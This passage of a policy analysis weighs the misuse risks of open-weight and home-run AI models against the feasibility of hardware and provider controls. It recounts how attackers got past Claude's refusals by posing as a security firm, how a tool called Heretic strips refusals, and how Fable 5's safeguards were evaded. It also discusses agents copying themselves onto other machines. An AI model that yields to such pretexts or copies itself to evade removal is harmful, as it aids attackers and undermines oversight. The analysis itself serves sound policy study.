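Two of the conditions behind the recommendation have changed since 2024. NTIA wrote then that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than sources on the internet. At least one leading developer no longer says this about its best model. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks, and its advice depended on building that capacity. *Beyond the Binary* notes that President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some open models, including GLM-5.2, but a model tested after publication can no longer be recalled.

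Monitoring is a defensible choice for the models that fit on a home machine today. It is harder to defend for the next generation of models unless someone decides in advance which test result would trigger action.

### Biological weapons

The best measurement comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a real laboratory. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) were the core of the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus common in gene therapy, not a dangerous one.

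The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

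Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

Several details help explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a physical skill that is hard to explain in text.

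The trial was too small to settle the matter. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Fewer did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard calculation suggests a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

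The trial's participants used hosted models released up to August 2025. Home models trail the frontier by roughly eight months to a year, so by mid-2026 a gaming card could run models with similar overall scores, though small models recall fewer facts. The trial is therefore a rough guide to how much a local model would have helped a novice in 2026, but a poor guide to the models the same card will run in 2028.

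In the earlier example of ten attackers, each with a 1% chance of success, a model that multiplied that chance by 1.4 would add 0.04 expected successes, while one that multiplied it by ten would add 0.9. However, the trial's ratio applies to single laboratory tasks, and a plot involves many other steps.

**Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5.** In June 2026, Anthropic gave a more worrying assessment of its own model, writing in the system card (the document that describes its tests) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It treats the model as capable of helping to make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model did not cross the next threshold, for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

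This claim is about marginal risk, and it contradicts what NTIA could say in 2024. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version, it described uplift as helping attackers do serious harm in ways that other sources could not.

Anthropic's statement doesn't contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues, which measured how novices performed with older models. Anthropic was judging what a newer model could do for people with money and presumably some expertise. Such people can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. But the statement is a developer's judgement about its own product, and nobody has tested it with a similar trial.

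Anthropic can limit this help because it hosts the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. A developer that published the weights of an equally capable model could not control which users got which form.

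If the best open-weight models of any size trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open-weight model comparable to Mythos 5 would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. A version that runs on a home machine would follow between February and June 2027. These dates are very uncertain, because the lag estimates come from tests of general ability and hacking, and a developer might filter dangerous biology out of the training data.

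NTIA's report includes a sample grid for deciding what to do about such a model. One side lists who the model enables to make a weapon, from an average adult to someone with a specialised doctorate, and the other lists how hard the materials are to get. Restricting open weights is an option for every group except people with doctorates, for whom the options are controlling materials, tightening the fine-tuning of hosted models or doing nothing. NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration, but the reasoning is sound. A model that helps only experts adds few potential attackers, compared with millions if it helps ordinary adults. A larger trial with novices would therefore be more useful for judging the risk from home models than another warning about well-resourced groups.

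### Cyberattack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case that supports both sides. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity, which it traced to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. It got past Claude's refusals by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing defences. Claude then carried out 80–90% of the operation on its own.

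Supporters of restriction can point out that a model did most of the work in one group's spying operation, and that Anthropic was able to stop it because the model ran on Anthropic's servers. If the group had used a local copy, no provider would have been there to notice the operation or close an account.

Their opponents can reply that the attackers chose a hosted model even though they could have downloaded an open one. A ban on open weights would not have prevented the attack, and the hosted model's safeguards did not stop it from starting.

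Both arguments fit the facts of 2025, but the opponents' argument has become weaker. The group presumably chose Claude because it was better than the open models of the time. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, the open-weight GLM-5.2 later got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after discovering the espionage. The memory GLM-5.2 needs is expensive for a hobbyist but trivial for a government, so a state-backed group that wanted to avoid detection could now probably get comparable help from a model on its own servers.

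Whether this raises the total damage depends on what tools defenders have. In their low estimate for finding software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. That may still be true. Michigan Public reports that security researchers told NPR that companies using the best hosted models to find and repair flaws may be ahead of attackers who rely on open ones. An open model as capable as Mythos would remove much of that advantage, at least for organisations that had not yet repaired their flaws.

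In July 2026, *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, described a fictional case in which a Chinese company publishes such a model. The fictional model has well over a trillion parameters, so the danger comes from criminal syndicates and others who can obtain racks of chips, not from somebody with a Mac Mini. Three contributors put the chance that Beijing would allow a real release with little intervention at 20%, 35% and 45%. These are informed guesses about Beijing's decision and don't estimate how much damage would follow.

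Small models matter more for crude attacks. In 2024, NTIA thought that open weights might help attackers most with phishing and similar deception in the near term. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card can write a convincing email, but so can a hosted model if the user doesn't reveal the email's purpose. Local models may therefore add little to the harm from phishing, even if many criminals use them.

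### Sexual-abuse imagery

The clearest evidence of added harm concerns sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent. NTIA found that open models had increased this risk compared with both closed models and older software. Making realistic fakes with photo-editing tools took skill and considerable time. Someone can now fine-tune an open model with only a set of photographs of the victim, and "nudifying" apps built on such models take even less effort.

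The number of images also causes harm. NTIA warned that offenders could produce enough images to overwhelm the moderators and police who have to examine them. Many of the images are realistic enough for people to mistake for photographs.

Hosted models contribute too. Somebody used a closed model to make the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024, and NPR reports that people have generated deepfake child abuse material with popular chatbots despite their guardrails. But the provider of a hosted model, unlike the developer of a locally run one, can block such requests once it discovers them.

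NTIA cites researchers who documented significant increases in this material but says precise estimates are difficult to produce. There is therefore good evidence that open models made the problem worse, but much weaker evidence of how much.

The harm from AI-generated abuse material does little to support limits on capable models or powerful machines. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model that people have used to make such material, has 860 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up less than 2 GB. NTIA was asked to study models with at least about 10 billion parameters, so its best-documented example of harm involved a model too small to qualify. A threshold meant for advanced AI would miss such a model, and a limit on home hardware would have to cover phones to stop people running it.

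Kapoor and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to stop these models from spreading. They would act against versions tailored for abuse and websites that distribute the images. Developers could also keep abuse material out of their training data, which the makers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed to do.

### Agents that copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute has found that models are getting better at the separate steps an agent would need to copy itself to other computers, but it cautions that success in simplified tests does not mean an agent could do this under real conditions. The harm is still a projection, since none of the incidents described earlier involved an agent that kept copies of itself running on strangers' machines.

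Open weights would make one of the steps, getting a model to run on, much easier. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can download another copy from a public website, whereas one that runs on a hosted model must either steal closely guarded weights or keep getting access from the provider. The open-weight agent would still face the limits of size and detection described earlier.

Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis because they considered the scenarios speculative. Someone applying their six questions to self-copying could describe the threat and the existing defences against computer worms, but would have no real cases to answer the fourth question with. The lack of cases is a reason to run more realistic tests. It doesn't show that the risk is low, since an agent might first succeed soon after a model gained the last ability it needed.

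### Why offline misuse is under-counted

Providers can count the misuse they detect. A catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE lists 37 numbered threat groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. Nobody can compile a similar list for models that run on private computers.

Evidence of local misuse comes mostly from people who talk about it, so it leaves out careful attackers, who would not post about what they do. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" model how much explosive would destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic, the program that removes refusals, to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Neither example shows that anyone committed a crime or that a model would have made one easier.

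Comparing recorded cases of hosted and local misuse can be very misleading because the two are detected at different rates. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people misuse hosted models and another 1,000 misuse local ones. If providers detect 20% of the first group, and police discover 2% of the second by searching suspects' computers, the records will contain 200 hosted cases and 20 local ones. Hosted misuse would look ten times as common, although the true numbers were equal.

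The size of the under-count depends on the harm. Abandoned plans leave almost no trace, while a company usually learns eventually that somebody has broken into its network, even if it never finds out which model helped. A successful attack with a pandemic virus would be impossible to miss, and nobody has recorded one. That absence can rule out a very high risk, but not a lower risk that would still be intolerable. If the chance of such an attack were 50% a year, the probability of three years without one would be about 13%. If the chance were 10% a year, it would be about 73%.

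The lack of widespread catastrophic misuse is some evidence of safety, so Özcan and colleagues went slightly too far when they wrote in 2025 that it "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". But the absence of records doesn't show that secret misuse is common either. Anyone who wants to restrict local models still has to give a reason to expect harm, such as test results showing what the models can do.

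Better evidence is possible, and the table gives examples of results that should change people's minds.

| Harm | Result suggesting that local models add a lot | Result suggesting that they add little |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | In a large trial, novices with a modified open model succeed far more often than those with a safeguarded hosted model | The same trial finds little difference, even with the best open models |
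| Cyberattack | Investigators often find open models behind attacks that the culprits could not have managed before | Attackers keep choosing hosted models after open ones have caught up |
| Abuse imagery | Most newly seized images come from local models | Most come from hosted services or older software |
| Self-copying agents | An agent keeps copies running in a realistic test, despite attempts to remove them | Agents keep failing such tests as models improve |

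The first row requires a trial that compares an open model with a hosted one whose safeguards are working, which would address NTIA's first comparison. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, which addresses the second. Evidence for the second and third rows would require police and security companies to record which models they find on seized machines.

Hong and colleagues published the results of the laboratory trial on 18 February 2026, almost six months after it ended on 22 August 2025. Open-weight models take about that long to catch up with closed ones, so if a trial starts when a hosted model is released, people may be able to download an equally capable model before the results come out.

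## Whether restrictions built into hardware could work

Once a dangerous model is on private disks, the last place to intervene is the machine that runs it. Engineers and legislators have proposed several controls that chip makers could build into hardware. Nearly all are meant for data-centre chips, and most would check where a chip is or whether its owner has permission to use it, but not which model it is running.

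### Finding a chip by timing its reply

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

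maximum distance = delay × speed of light ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur buys a chip and a smuggler moves it to Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 km away. Its reply to a server near Kuala Lumpur would then take at least about 17 milliseconds. The smuggler can only delay the reply further, which makes the chip look farther away. To fool the server, someone would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from another machine near Kuala Lumpur.

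Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says delay-based checks appear to be the most promising way to locate a chip.

Nvidia already offers something similar. Its Fleet Intelligence software, launched in December 2025, collects data from the chips in a data centre and can report where they are. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that the software cannot disable a chip and that smugglers could decline to install it. In November 2026, however, Nvidia began requiring it from South-East Asian cloud companies that want to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise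 in renting out accelerators) outside the United States.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia ships millions a year and has not announced penalties for customers who refuse the software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the software can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the two newest generations, and that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it remotely.

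### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips. Legislators introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not by 4 December.

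Representative Bill Huizenga offered a detailed version in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a timed location check, an on-site inspection or a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. Chip owners might have to report failed checks and signs of tampering. The final wording may differ, though Eastland's sources describe the changes as minimal.

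In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who supports the Act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the checks were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions. Nvidia's own software is better evidence of feasibility than Foster's recollection, at least where the data centre's operator cooperates.

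A determined smuggler might still exploit the inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text specifies "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which would give a company time to bring missing chips back. Congress also extended the main deadline from 180 days to a year, and stronger mechanisms might not be required for about four years. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the quoted clauses support both complaints.

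The Act would not affect home users. Huizenga's version does not require checks on chips inside the United States or on chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), was less clear. It defined the covered chips by their export classification, and the most powerful gaming cards share a classification with data-centre chips, so it might have covered a gaming card sold abroad.

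### Licences that expire and limits on linking chips

Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* cites a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that timed location checks were the most effective and cheapest way to detect smuggling. But the study also found that these checks cannot switch a chip off and give warning only after it has moved.

Foster wants a stronger measure. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to propose one early in 2027. Under such a scheme, the chip would need a signed permit that expired after a set time or number of operations. Aguirre's proposal for short-lived permission, described earlier, works the same way. Part of the technology is already in use. Nvidia's software for sharing one graphics chip among several users slows down if the customer has no valid licence.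 But no law requires AI chips to have expiring licences.

Another idea is to limit how many chips a buyer can connect. Training a leading model requires thousands of accelerators that exchange data very quickly. A chip that could make fast connections only within a small group would be poorly suited to that training but still useful for modest jobs.

The United States tried a looser version in 2022, when its export rules restricted chips partly by the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the H800, an H100 with slower links, for Chinese customers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s by designing its software around the slower links. In 2023 the government dropped the link-speed test and restricted the H800 by its arithmetic speed instead.

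Connection limits would do almost nothing to restrict home use. A model running on a single gaming card needs no link to other cards. When several desktops share a large model, each passes on only a short list of numbers for every token. In DeepSeek-V3 that list has 7,168 entries, about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each, so ten tokens a second would require 140 kilobytes a second, far less than ordinary home Wi-Fi can carry.

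James Petrie and colleagues proposed the most ambitious design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It would enclose each accelerator in a tamper-resistant case with a separate secure processor, which would check each job against agreed rules before letting it run. Governments could update the rules together. A company might use the system to prove that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing its data.

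| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | What it could do on a home machine |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Available as software for data-centre chips | Reveal the country, but not the model |
| Expiring licence | Proposed for AI chips | Stop all use of the chip, lawful or not |
| Limit on linking chips | Tried through export rules, then dropped | Almost nothing |
| Flexible guarantees | A design with no commercial product | Check jobs, if makers built it into consumer chips |

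### How phones and consoles are locked

A home computer could be locked with technology that phones and game consoles have used for years. When an iPhone starts, permanent code in its chip checks whether Apple has signed the next piece of software. That software checks the next piece, and so on until the operating system is running. The operating system blocks programs that Apple has not approved. An outside service can use remote attestation to check that the device started this way.

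Most PCs have similar parts, but the owner usually controls them. Windows computers can check signatures at start-up through a feature called Secure Boot, which owners can generally turn off. Some companies already penalise people who do. The shooting game Battlefield 6 will not run on a PC without Secure Boot, because its publisher wants to keep out cheats. To lock PCs, a government would mainly have to decide which software to approve and prevent owners from turning Secure Boot off.

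Locks built into game consoles have often held for years, but rarely forever. Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, originally let owners install Linux. Sony withdrew that option in 2010, and within a year hackers had broken the console's signature system. In 2018 researchers found a flaw in the Nintendo Switch's permanent start-up code. Nintendo could fix new consoles but not the millions it had already sold.

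The lock on Microsoft's Xbox One went unbroken for much longer. Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode for a small fee, so hobbyists had less reason to attack the lock. A maker of locked AI hardware could not fully offer that compromise, because the hobbyists' programs might include the forbidden model.

Phones also show that an approved program can run unapproved models. A model is a file of numbers that a program reads, much as a music player reads a song. PocketPal AI, an app in Apple's own store, lets people download open-weight models from Hugging Face and run them on an iPhone. Apple has approved the app but not every model a user might load into it. An effective AI lock would have to require approval for models as well as programs.

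### Why the machine cannot easily recognise a model

To allow only approved models, a device would first have to recognize which files are models. It could then check each one for a signature showing approval and refuse any without it. But programmers don't have to label a file as a model, and games and engineering programs also load large files of numbers.

A ban on known models would also be hard to enforce. Any change to a model changes its digital fingerprint, so every quantised, fine-tuned or merged copy would need its own entry on the list of banned models. Software could instead compare a file's numbers with those of banned models, since a lightly modified copy remains close to the original. But it would have to inspect everything in the computer's memory, and owners could rearrange the numbers without changing the model's answers.

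The chip could also examine the computations it runs, but games and scientific programs use much the same arithmetic as language models, and many games now run AI models. In 2025 Nvidia rebuilt DLSS, its software for sharpening game images, around a transformer, the same general design that language models use. A chip that could reliably detect a transformer would still have to distinguish a game from a chatbot, and a harmless chatbot from a dangerous one with the same number of parameters.

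A model modified so that it no longer refuses requests performs exactly the same operations, in the same order, as the approved original, and only the numbers differ. The chip would have to determine what those numbers make the model do, which researchers cannot yet do reliably even with full access to a model.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict one use of its gaming cards. In early 2021, people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and gamers could not find any in the shops. That February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The company said the card's chip, firmware and driver software would check one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

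Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly published a test driver that removed the limit on mining speed. It released revised cards, but by August 2021 miners' software could run the limited cards at about 70% of full mining speed. In May 2022 a mining company, NiceHash, released a program that restored full speed on most models. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia soon dropped the limit.

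Nvidia had several advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It had to recognise only one repetitive calculation, it designed the chip and the driver itself, and gamers had no reason to help the miners. The mining limit still lasted only about 15 months. After one company broke it, other miners could download its workaround.

The precedent partly worked, since miners earned less from the restricted cards for about a year and some presumably bought fewer of them. Halving the speed hurt miners because their income depended on it, but it would matter much less to somebody who wanted advice from a model. At the speed SpecPicks measured for a 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, a limit would have to slow the card more than ninefold before the user had to wait for the words.

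### Where a gaming card ends and a data-centre chip begins

A hardware rule needs a line between restricted and unrestricted chips. The table gives Nvidia's and AMD's published specifications.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | 210–419, depending on the precision of running totals | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
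| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395, in a desktop | About 59 | 128 GB, shared | 256 GB/s |
| Nvidia H100 data-centre chip | 989 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s |
| Nvidia B200 data-centre chip | About 2,250 | 180 GB | Up to 8,000 GB/s |

The machines rank differently by memory than by arithmetic speed or bandwidth. A limit on arithmetic speed would restrict the RTX 5090 gaming card long before the AMD desktop, even though the desktop can hold much larger models, while a limit on memory would restrict the desktop before the H100. Arithmetic speed separates gaming cards from data-centre chips more clearly than bandwidth does. The RTX 5090 has less than half the H100's arithmetic speed but more than half its bandwidth, and the next gaming card may come closer on both.

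Price makes the line between gaming cards and data-centre chips harder to defend. At its launch price of $1,999, an RTX 5090 offered roughly three to seven times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100 at about $31,000. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* similarly found that top gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and were three to six times as cost-effective on paper.

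IAPS studied whether China could get around export controls by stockpiling gaming cards. It estimated that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or millions of cards over ten years, and that better enforcement could cut the number by about two-thirds. The cards would be weaker in practice than their specifications suggest, and IAPS expected data-centre chips to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. It concluded that a stockpile could support significant AI development but could not keep China level with the leaders.

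The study predates GPT-5, so its forecasts of when such a stockpile could train a model of that size are out of date, but its analysis of the threshold is still useful. IAPS found that chip designers could get around every technical definition it considered, and advised the US government to keep asking whether a company designed or marketed a chip for data centres. It also recommended that officials assess future gaming cards and refuse export exemptions to any that were highly suitable for large AI jobs.

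Nvidia's cards for China illustrate the difficulty of building restrictions into hardware. Under US rules from 2023, officials score a chip by multiplying its peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A score of 4,800 triggers the strictest controls. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700. In January 2025 Nvidia introduced the RTX 5090 D for China, with its AI arithmetic reduced to score about 4,750. The card complied with the rule but kept the same 32 GB of memory and the same bandwidth, so its maximum speed for generating text stayed the same and home users lost almost nothing that mattered to them.

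Workshops can undo some hardware limits after the sale. IAPS cites reports that Chinese workshops were fitting gaming cards with more memory for AI. Gaming and professional cards can also use the same chip. Nvidia's AD102, for example, is in both the RTX 4090 gaming card and several professional products. Tom's Hardware reports that the smuggled goods traced by investigators at the non-profit C4ADS included the AD102 series.

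A limit on a cluster's total computing power, such as MIRI's ceiling of 16 H100s, avoids much of this because it counts all the hardware in one place, however Nvidia markets each card. Sixteen H100s have about as much memory as 40 RTX 5090s, far more than an ordinary home would have. A limit that high would not stop anyone from running a dangerous model on one card.

### Controls that need a provider

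Instead of restricting chips, a regulator could monitor what models do while they run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to do this and rated how close each was to practical use. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already had the underlying technology in commercial use. They include counting tokens, identifying customers, filtering answers, limiting the number of requests and suspending a customer's access.

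These ratings apply only to models that commercial providers host. Ansari treats home machines as a gap in the study's coverage and does not rate any mechanism for them. The omission is understandable because the available controls mostly depend on a company between the user and the model, which local inference lacks. Ansari identifies no shared system that could monitor a model on an unsupervised home machine.

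Ansari also distinguishes four parties who might defeat a control: the model's developer, the company that runs it, the person who uses it and anyone who fine-tunes it. The company can monitor those who use or fine-tune the model, but on a home machine one person can fill every role except developer. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, and rates no mechanism as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

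Two of the less developed mechanisms could, in principle, work without anyone having to trust the owner. The first would use a secure area of a chip to certify which model produced an answer. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips have this technology, but Ansari found that no major provider offered it to customers of its hosted models. The second would have a computer produce a mathematical proof that it had used a particular model. For a leading model, producing that proof would take many times more computing than producing the answer, and Ansari estimates that such methods need 5 to 10 years of research.

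A hospital or a court could use either method to verify that an answer came from an approved model, but neither method could reveal that the owner had also run a forbidden model and kept the answer private.

The ratings are somewhat subjective. Ansari assigned them alone, and a second person who checked seven of the 20 agreed on five. The other two differed by one step, which would not change the conclusions about home machines.

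### Machines already sold and makers abroad

A new rule would apply only to new hardware unless the government recalled old computers or persuaded their owners to install a lock. Nvidia's RTX 3090, which went on sale in September 2020, has 24 GB of memory. That is enough to hold Qwen3.8 27B, released almost six years later, and the card's memory bandwidth allows it to generate up to 69 tokens a second. Its owners therefore gained access to a far more capable model without buying anything.

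If owners retired a tenth of their unlocked machines each year, 59% would still be working after five years and 35% after ten. High memory prices probably slow retirement, because people keep old computers for longer. A lock would also make unlocked machines more valuable, so some owners would sell them instead of throwing them away. Developers would continue to fit more capable models into the same memory.

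Foreign manufacturers could also continue to sell unlocked machines. The United States has the most influence over Nvidia and AMD, but Chinese companies make accelerators and graphics cards too. IAPS thought that Chinese AI chips would probably perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. That would leave China behind in training the largest models, but a home machine needs only a gaming card's performance. A country outside the agreement could therefore supply the world with unlocked desktops without matching Nvidia's best chips.

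Huizenga's amendment accounts for this kind of competition even for data-centre chips. It would let the Commerce Secretary waive the security requirements if they placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness, after considering whether unregulated foreign chips were available in large numbers. The waiver is reasonable for a law about exports, but foreign makers could weaken the rule within the United States by refusing to join.

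Smuggling is already hard to prevent with much more expensive equipment. C4ADS (2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities, other South-East Asian countries and obscure company structures. This suggests that it would be difficult to track millions of cheaper cards that people can legally resell. It is not evidence that compulsory location checks would fail, because they did not yet exist.

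### The danger of a universal off switch

The strongest hardware controls would let a regulator disable every chip of a certain kind. An attacker who stole the regulator's keys might be able to do the same. Even without an attack, a faulty instruction could affect millions of machines at once. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals. That update reached only computers with CrowdStrike's software, whereas a compulsory off switch would be in every new machine.

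Chip companies can lose keys as well. Hackers who broke into Nvidia in February 2022 stole certificates it had used to sign software, and criminals later used them to make malware look legitimate. The hackers also demanded that Nvidia remove its limit on cryptocurrency mining. A key that controlled AI on every home computer would attract much more capable thieves, including governments.

Suspicion that a chip contains hidden controls can hurt its sales, even without proof. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and a remote shutdown feature, according to a report quoted by the security expert Schneier in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Nvidia denied the claims. Its chief security officer, David Reber, said there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", as quoted in PC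 Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it avoids this danger. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the law "explicitly forbids" kill switches and spyware. That overstates Huizenga's text, which provides only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism such as a kill switch. A company could still add one voluntarily, and the clause preserves whatever other powers the government has. Still, a location check alone is much safer than a licence that can disable the chip.

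Critics still have some reason to expect further demands. IAPS suggested in 2024 that regulators might eventually combine location checks with the power to lock or slow a noncompliant chip, and Foster's proposed licence would do something similar. For home computers, the danger also depends on who would control that power and whether anyone could stop them from using it for other purposes.

### What a partial barrier could achieve

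Supporters don't claim that hardware controls would stop everyone. IAPS argues that location checks would deter some smugglers and catch others. CAIS Action Fund notes that companies with data centres disconnected from the internet could use inspections instead. A smuggler who has to bribe inspectors, hide chips or keep moving them pays more per chip and can gather fewer.

This reply is persuasive for large data centres, where each chip adds to the chance of detection. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips. If each smuggled chip independently has a 1% chance of exposing the operation, a smuggler with even 1,000 has less than one chance in 20,000 of escaping notice. But someone running a capable model at home needs only one chip, and so has a 99% chance of escaping notice.

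A lock on home computers could still delay an inexperienced attacker. Most console owners never break their console's lock, and many people who might misuse a model have little technical skill. The delay would be shorter if a skilled group published an easy bypass, as happened with the mining limit.

The benefit of a hardware lock depends heavily on how long it lasts. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten new attackers try every year for five years, and each has, as in the earlier example, a 10% chance of success with a capable model and a 1% chance without it. If there is no lock, the expected number of successes is five. If a lock stops half of the attackers from using the model in the first year, and somebody then publishes a bypass, the number falls only to 4.55, even assuming every machine has a lock from the first day. If the lock held for all five years, the number would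 be 2.75, which might justify a considerable burden.

A lock on home computers would also probably come too late. If the Chip Security Act passes in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to require checks, which would cover only exported data-centre chips. If the current lag holds, a home model with general abilities comparable to Mythos 5 could appear by June 2027. No comparable bill for home computers is before Congress, and even if one passed quickly, people would already own millions of machines that could run such a model.

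## Who gains control when access is restricted

Whoever controlled a lock on home computers could decide which models millions of people ran. Howard and other critics expect restrictions to concentrate power in a few companies and governments. Nobody has locked home computers in this way, so the best evidence comes from hosted models, which a provider can already switch off at any time.

### The order of 12 June 2026

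On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic limited it to a small group of trusted partners for finding and repairing software flaws.

Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

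At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for every customer. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

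The department's legal authority was uncertain. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. But someone using Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is a stretch to call this a release of technology, since the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation.

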